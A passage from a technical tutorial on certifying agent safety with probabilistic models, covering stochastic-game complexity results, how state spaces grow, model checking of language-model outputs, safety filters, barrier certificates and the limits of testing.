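If the agent still has choices, the certificate must also include one move for each of Min's states, and the inequality has to hold for that move. At the junction, the numbers 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 satisfy the inequality with the move "go left". For Reach, the solver can find suitable moves from the numbers alone by picking the move with the lowest average in each of Min's states. But in mean-payoff games, where the payoff is a long-run average, finding optimal strategies from known values is as hard as solving the game from scratch (*Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*,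 2026).

Reversing the inequalities does not prove a lower bound. With *wait* in the model, the numbers 0.5 for *clear* and 1 for *close* satisfy the reversed inequalities, since some move in each state has an average at least as high as the state's number. But the true risk from *clear* is 0.130. A proof that a policy fails its requirement should instead give the environment's attack. Fixing the moves *crowd* and *shadow* leaves a Markov chain in which play ends with probability 1, and solving two linear equations gives its exact risk, 3/23.

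### The complexity of MDPs and turn-based games

Linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time. With the polynomial methods available until November 2026, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the probabilities. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI has found a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of operations does not grow with the number of digits.

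In 1992, Anne Condon showed that for turn-based games, the question "is the value at least p?" is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a "yes", the proof is a memoryless strategy for Max. Fixing that strategy leaves an MDP for Min, and linear programming confirms that Min can't push the probability below p. For a "no", the proof is a memoryless strategy for Min. For decades, though, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these proofs.

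*Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, July 2026) gave the fastest randomised algorithm then known for these games. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than an exponential function but much faster than a polynomial.

In October came algorithms that run in quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes such algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, obtained a similar result by a more general method. They treat one round of value iteration as a function f of d numbers, one for each state. If play stops with probability at least γ in every step, applying f to two inputs multiplies the largest difference between them by at most 1 − γ. Value iteration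 then needs about (1/γ) · log(1/ε) rounds to reach precision ε, which is exponential if γ is exponentially small. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm needs at most

(log(1/(γε)))^(C log² d)

arithmetic operations and evaluations of f, where C is a constant.

The algorithm maintains a cube that contains the solution and shortens every side by one eighth in each round. After 104 rounds, a side that started at length 1 is shorter than one millionth. Along each coordinate, the solution is at least half a side away from one of the two opposite faces, so at least one face can safely move inwards. To find out which, the algorithm splits the coordinates into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each half. The resulting labels are reliable only when a face is extremely close to the solution, so the algorithm takes majority votes over many labels to make them accurate enough.

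To solve a turn-based game that may never stop, one adds a tiny stopping probability and computes the result precisely enough to recover the original game's exact value. Two different arguments support a quasipolynomial bound. OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising a number in one state never lowers the update in another, while Soleymani and Farina's written proof doesn't need this. The program Lean has also checked proofs of some results in OpenAI's collection.

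The bound is of little practical use. With 10,000 states, log² d is about 85, so even if C were 1 and log(1/(γε)) were only 100, the bound would be about 10¹⁷⁰ operations.

Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (28 November 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the optimal strategy in a turn-based (also called perfect-information) zero-sum stochastic game. The algorithm settles a question that Asadi and Chatterjee still described as open that month. It also covers Patrol and other requirements with nested fixed points, because Soleymani and Farina list polynomial-time reductions between turn-based reachability, parity and mean-payoff games.

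A combinatorial, strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming would also solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time, a known result that *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) restates.

Grobelna and colleagues note that value iteration and strategy iteration are usually faster than linear programming on MDPs in practice, although linear programming takes polynomial time and the other two take exponential time in the worst case.

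### The complexity of concurrent games

Concurrent games are harder to solve exactly because their values can be irrational. Suppose the agent and the environment each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. Different picks lead to *unsafe*, and two 1s end play safely. Two 0s lead to a new round with probability 1/2 and otherwise end play safely. Solving the matrix game gives

x = 1/(2 − x/2), so x² − 4x + 2 = 0 and x = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

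A certificate can still use simple fractions. Suppose x = 0.6 and the agent picks 0 with probability 0.6. If the environment picks 0, the average risk is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58. If it picks 1, the risk is 0.6. Neither risk exceeds 0.6, so 0.6 is a valid bound.

In some games, near-optimal strategies require doubly exponentially small probabilities, which take exponential space to write out, so earlier methods couldn't just guess a strategy and check it. Asadi and Chatterjee proved in November 2026 that approximating the value is still in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. They also proved that deciding whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, when one of the two is true, is in both NP and coNP.

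Comparing the exact value with a threshold appears harder. Asadi and Chatterjee show that this problem and its complement both reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. The intermediate numbers can be enormous. For example, squaring 2 forty times gives a number with about a trillion binary digits.

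It remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of a concurrent reachability game. Asadi and Chatterjee note that the problem is at least as hard as solving turn-based games, but this isn't evidence of difficulty if turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time. Soleymani and Farina's method approximates concurrent games with a known stopping probability γ in quasipolynomial time. This bound doesn't extend to unlimited reachability if γ has to be doubly exponentially small, because log(1/γ) is then exponential.

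All these bounds are in terms of the number of states, moves and transitions in the explicit model. If a state is made up of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can therefore take time exponential in the number of facts.

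## How large an agent the method can handle

The hall robot's model has only four states. A real agent's state is a list of numbers, and the finite model grows exponentially with the length of that list.

### Growth with the number of variables

If a grid divides the range of each of d state variables into 20 intervals, it has 20^d cells. A time limit of k steps adds a clock with k + 1 values, and each bit of memory in the agent doubles the number of states.

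| State variables | Grid cells | With a 100-step clock | With the clock and ten bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 40,400 | 41 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 16 million | 17 billion |
| 6 | 64 million | 6.5 billion | 7 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

The grid must also cover the agent's surroundings. The state of a robot on a flat floor includes two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, and each person it has to avoid adds four more. The grid has about 26 billion cells with one person nearby and 4 × 10¹⁵ with two.

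Increasing precision also requires many more cells in high dimensions. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

The overhead from the clock is the easiest to reduce. Value iteration computes the risks for k steps using only the risks for k − 1 steps, so a solver can run k rounds on the original grid. This still takes k times as long as one round, but memory use doesn't grow unless the designer stores the best attack for each time.

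The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so even a solver that runs in polynomial time in the number of states, such as the one for turn-based games that Kalai listed in November 2026, takes exponential time in the number of variables. In ten dimensions, storing one eight-byte number per cell takes 82 terabytes. The designer also has to build the model before solving it, which would take about 325 years on one processor at one millisecond per cell.

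A short program can often describe the dynamics without listing the states, but no algorithm can quickly solve every game given in this form. Deciding who wins a reachability game described by a short program is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Larger systems therefore need special structure that a designer can exploit.

### When the agent has memory

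The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's own memory. Suppose a robot alternates between braking and driving on, starting with braking, and uses one bit to remember what it did last. A person may wait or step out, and stepping out ends the encounter. As before, the person is hit with probability 0.02 if the robot brakes and 0.5 if it drives on.

A model without the bit can represent only that the robot brakes half the time, which gives a risk of 0.26. But a person who has watched the robot can wait until it is about to drive on and then step out. The probability of a collision is then 0.5, so 0.26 is not a valid bound.

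The person's strategy depends on the previous step. No strategy that ignores the past achieves more than 0.26 against this robot, so a search through memoryless opponents would miss the attack. Once the designer adds the bit to the state, the attack becomes memoryless and the theorem applies again.

A recurrent neural network has much more memory, because it passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. A list of 64 numbers adds 64 variables to the state. Even if only the sign of each number mattered, every physical state would split into 2⁶⁴ states, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

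A designer can leave out the policy's memory and let the environment choose, in each physical state, any action that the policy might take for some value of that memory. This is sound because the real action is always among the options. It gives the exact risk of 0.5 for the alternating robot, but the bound is usually looser because the environment can choose sequences of actions that the real memory would never produce.

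A language model's memory is the text it reads. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is a Markov chain whose states are all the texts of up to K tokens. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They estimate that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions.

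*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that only a tiny fraction of these texts are meaningful. If the environment writes part of the text, a worst-case certificate must also cover the meaningless ones, because an attacker can write nonsense. If the agent uses tools, the state also includes whatever its actions have changed outside the text, such as files.

### What researchers have checked for language models

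In a model of text generation, each state is the text so far, and each possible next token leads to a longer text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ five-token continuations, so researchers discard the unlikely ones.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, up to a maximum of k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, they computed a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B would continue "The player won because" with male terms within five tokens. The finite model had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check.

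This number is only a lower bound, because the discarded texts may contain male terms too. If the limit of 15 tokens never applies, each step keeps at least 0.8 of the probability, and five steps keep at least 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The true probability could therefore be as high as 0.0365 + 0.67 ≈ 0.71. Another experiment went ten tokens deep with α = 0.6, so the share guaranteed to be kept is only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006.

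In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) add the discarded probability to the result to get a proved upper bound. They tested a GPT-2 model with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. They discarded tokens with a probability below 0.5%, as well as very unlikely texts, and stopped after 20 tokens. Averaged over the test inputs, the probability of a complete, well-formed plan was between 0.974 and 1.000.

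None of the plans that were kept had steps in a forbidden order. But a safety certificate has to count the discarded probability as unsafe, so the proved upper limit on the probability of a forbidden order is 0.026 on average. Lowering the threshold for discarding tokens to 0.01% reduced the discarded probability only to about 0.019, because the model spreads it over many very unlikely texts.

Test accuracy doesn't show how much probability the analysis will discard. A version of the model trained on less data also scored 100% on the test set, yet the analysis discarded 9% of its probability. The test checked only the most likely output, but a deployed model that samples its output will sometimes produce less likely ones.

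With the same settings, the intervals were much wider for an 87-million-parameter model that writes chemical formulas. The finite models of it had up to 37,397 states. For the 90 prompts that yielded at least one chemically valid formula, complete formulas accounted for only 0.248 of the probability on average, and valid formulas for 0.084. Up to three quarters of the probability may therefore have been unresolved.

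Longer texts widen the gap. If an analysis discards 0.1% of the remaining probability at each token, it has discarded 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 after 1,000 tokens. The upper bound on any risk is then at least 0.63, even for a perfectly safe model.

Neither of these analyses includes an opponent. An opponent who writes a ten-token message from a vocabulary of 2,700 tokens has about 2 × 10³⁴ moves, too many to try one by one. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) let an opponent choose from a limited set of prompts for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their analysis is eight tokens deep and measures the risk for those prompts, but it doesn't bound the risk for all others.

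The text matters much less if the language model starts each decision from a fresh prompt. In the frozen-lake task of Gross and colleagues, the finite model needs only one state per square, plus one for falling in, however large the language model is. The language models they tested generally performed worse than ordinary reinforcement-learning policies.

Agents that plan over a growing transcript are harder to handle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study in its collection that applied PRISM-style model checking to the plans of language-model agents.

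### Splitting the system into factors

If random noise affects each state variable independently, a model can store a separate set of transition intervals for each variable. With four variables and 20 cells each, a move can have up to 160,000 next states, but 4 × 20 = 80 intervals are enough to describe it.

Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) build such models from data in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*. Their models needed up to 23 times less memory than ordinary interval MDPs built from the same data, and raised the certified probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. The bounds are better partly because the allowed probability of error is split among fewer intervals.

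The method requires known Lipschitz constants and independent noise. A gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways and also tilts it would violate independence. The transitions split into factors, but the risk depends on all the variables together, so the solver still has to store one number for each of the 160,000 cells. The benchmarks have at most four variables.

Modeling the parts of a system separately reduces the number of cells even more. A joint model of two robots with four variables each has 160,000² ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ cells, while two separate models have 320,000 in total. But each separate model has to include the other robot as part of the environment, with assumed limits on what it can do. The designer has to prove that both robots respect these limits, and the combined bound may be loose because each model's bound covers the worst behavior the limits allow the other robot.

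### Exploring only part of the model

A policy may visit only a small part of the state space, so Gross and Spieker's method builds only the states the policy can reach. In Crazy Climber, this left out four fifths of the states when the policy always took its most likely action. But a softmax policy gives every action a positive probability. When Gross and Spieker followed all of these actions, the model had as many states as the whole environment in all three environments they tested. An adversarial environment also enlarges the model, because a certificate has to cover every move the environment can make.

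The analysis can leave out a reachable state and remain sound if it treats that state as unsafe. The bound is then the highest probability, over all environment strategies, of reaching an unsafe state or leaving the explored part. Kelmendi and colleagues use this idea in their simulation-based algorithm and report that it gave speed-ups of orders of magnitude in earlier work on MDPs.

The savings depend on the environment. If it can steer play into unexplored states with probability 0.3, the bound stays at 0.3 or higher until the solver explores some of them. The approach works best when play stays within a small set of states most of the time, whatever strategy the environment uses.

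### Verifying a filter instead of the agent

A designer can place a small filter between the agent and the world and verify only the filter. The agent and the environment then play Max together, as with Baheri and Wei's filter, so the result still holds if the designer later retrains the agent.

This removes both the network and the agent's memory from the problem. Because the agent is now part of Max, the theorem on memoryless strategies applies to it. If the filter's decision depends only on the current physical state, an agent with a long transcript can do no more harm than the worst agent with no memory.

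Suppose a filter forces the robot to brake whenever a person is within reach. A person who steps out is then hit with probability 0.02, and one who follows close behind with probability 0.1. The worst-case risk per encounter is therefore 0.1, whatever network controls the robot. Without the filter, an unknown network might always drive on, and the risk would be 0.5. The policy from the earlier example, which brakes with probability 0.9, has a risk of 0.09 against a person who must commit before the robot acts. The filter's bound is slightly higher because it covers all policies.

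The filter may block safe actions, so the agent may complete fewer tasks. The filter also has to measure the physical state correctly and always have an acceptable action to offer. Writing the filter's model is harder for an agent that works with text than for one that moves through a hall, because someone has to decide which facts about the text matter for safety.

*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that tries to predict violations by language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* classifies the monitor's model as a Markov chain whose estimated probabilities come with a confidence level. A Markov chain has no choices for an adversary to make, so such a monitor can warn about typical behaviour but doesn't bound what an adversary could cause.

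### Proving the inequality without a grid

The previous step of the procedure checked an answer by confirming that no move raises the average risk. This argument doesn't need a finite number of states. Suppose B is a function of the real-valued state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Suppose also that, for every safe state s and every environment move b,

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s),

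where s′ is the next state. Then the probability of ever becoming unsafe from s is at most B(s), even if the environment remembers the whole past. A quantity whose average never rises is a supermartingale. Engineers often call a function such as B a barrier certificate.

For example, let a robot drive along a cliff, with x as its distance from the edge in metres. In each step, wind pushes it one metre towards the edge with a probability that the environment chooses between 0 and 1/3. Otherwise the robot moves one metre away. Take B(x) = 2^(−x). If the wind's probability is q, the average of B after the step is

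q · 2^(−(x−1)) + (1 − q) · 2^(−(x+1)) = (1/2 + 3q/2) · 2^(−x),

which is at most 2^(−x) because q ≤ 1/3. A robot that starts ten metres from the edge therefore falls with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, over unlimited time. One line of algebra covers infinitely many states, including distances that no finite grid would reach.

For a neural network policy, B is usually too hard to guess. A common approach is to train a second network as B on sampled states, then use a verifier to search for a state where the inequality fails. If the verifier finds one, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. The result is a proof only if the verifier covers every state, because a network can satisfy the inequality at every sampled state and still violate it elsewhere.

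The verifier usually divides the state space into boxes and bounds both sides of the inequality on each box, so the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of variables. Its advantages over a grid abstraction are that it can use large boxes where the inequality holds by a wide margin, and can check each box separately without storing transitions between them.

If no suitable B exists or training fails to find one, a designer can let the average of B rise by at most c per step. The probability of becoming unsafe within k steps is then at most B(s) + kc. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the bound becomes useless for long runs. Gracia and Lahijanian note that barrier methods are often limited to bounded time and more conservative than finite abstractions.

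*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the approach to systems that move in continuous time with random noise. Its certificate is a neural network that proves that, with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the system reaches its goal without becoming unsafe. Here β is how many times larger the certificate's value is in unsafe states than at the start, so β = 100 gives a probability of at least 0.99. According to the paper, deep policies often fail to achieve high probabilities, and designers then retrain them without clear guidance on what to change.

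Training a policy often also produces a value function, which might serve as a certificate. The value function estimates the total future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) note that the usual search for a supermartingale uses constrained optimisation, which scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces. They show that, with a suitable reward, the value function V gives a certificate directly.

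For a robot that must keep returning to its charger, the reward is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. The certificate is

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s).

W is never negative, because V can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If the expected time to reach the charger has an upper limit, W falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step while the robot is away from the charger. W can't keep falling at that rate without becoming negative, so the robot returns to the charger with probability 1.

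Abate and colleagues prove this for continuous states too, but they tested it only on finite grid worlds, where they could compute V exactly. Ordinary training produces an approximate value function, so a verifier would still have to check the inequality everywhere. The method also covers only properties that hold with probability 1, so it doesn't give a failure probability for a policy that sometimes fails. It models a random environment without an opponent.

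### How far testing goes

Testing avoids the growth in states altogether. If an agent fails with probability p per run, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, the answer is about 3/N. (The data-based intervals of the fourth step gave a slightly higher limit because they split the 5% between their two ends.)

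About 3,000 runs without a failure therefore show that the risk is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million show that it is below one in a million. The formula doesn't depend on the number of variables or the size of the network, so testers can use it for an agent with billions of parameters and a long transcript, as long as they can run the agent often enough.

A limit on risk found by testing holds only for the opponent, start states and run length used in the tests. The theorem on memoryless strategies leaves only finitely many opponents to test in a finite model, but a model with 20 states and two moves in each already has about a million. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001 against all of them, testers would need about 17,000 runs without a failure for each opponent, or about 18 billion runs in total. A linear program solves a model of this size almost instantly.

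Testing works better when designers know how the surroundings behave but can't build a model of the agent. When the surroundings may adapt to the agent, designers need a bound that holds for all strategies, and the size of the model becomes the main limit.

### Sizes of published examples

These examples, published between 2020 and 2026, show the scale of what researchers have analysed. They are not a list of records.

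| System | State | Time limit | Network | States in the finite model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (Bacci and Parker) | 4 numbers | 7 steps | 3 layers of 64 units | up to 75,000 |
| Mountain Car (Peper and colleagues) | 2 numbers | 200 steps | vision network and learned policy | about 1,000 |
| Crazy Climber (Gross and Spieker) | game image | none | 2 layers of 1,024 units | 40,960 |
| Chemical formulas (Spieker and colleagues) | text | 20 tokens | 87 million parameters | up to 37,397 |
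| Sentence continuations (Gross and colleagues) | text | 5 tokens | 7 billion parameters | up to 260,351 |

The networks differ greatly in size, but every finite model has fewer than 300,000 states. A method that only queries the network can handle a very large network if the task has few states or the text is short. Continuous systems remain small even when there is no neural network to verify. The four-room heating system and the planar robot of Nazeri and colleagues each have four variables.

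None of the five systems in the table faces an environment that chooses its moves. For the two language models, the discarded probability also leaves a wide gap between what the analysis found and what it can rule out.
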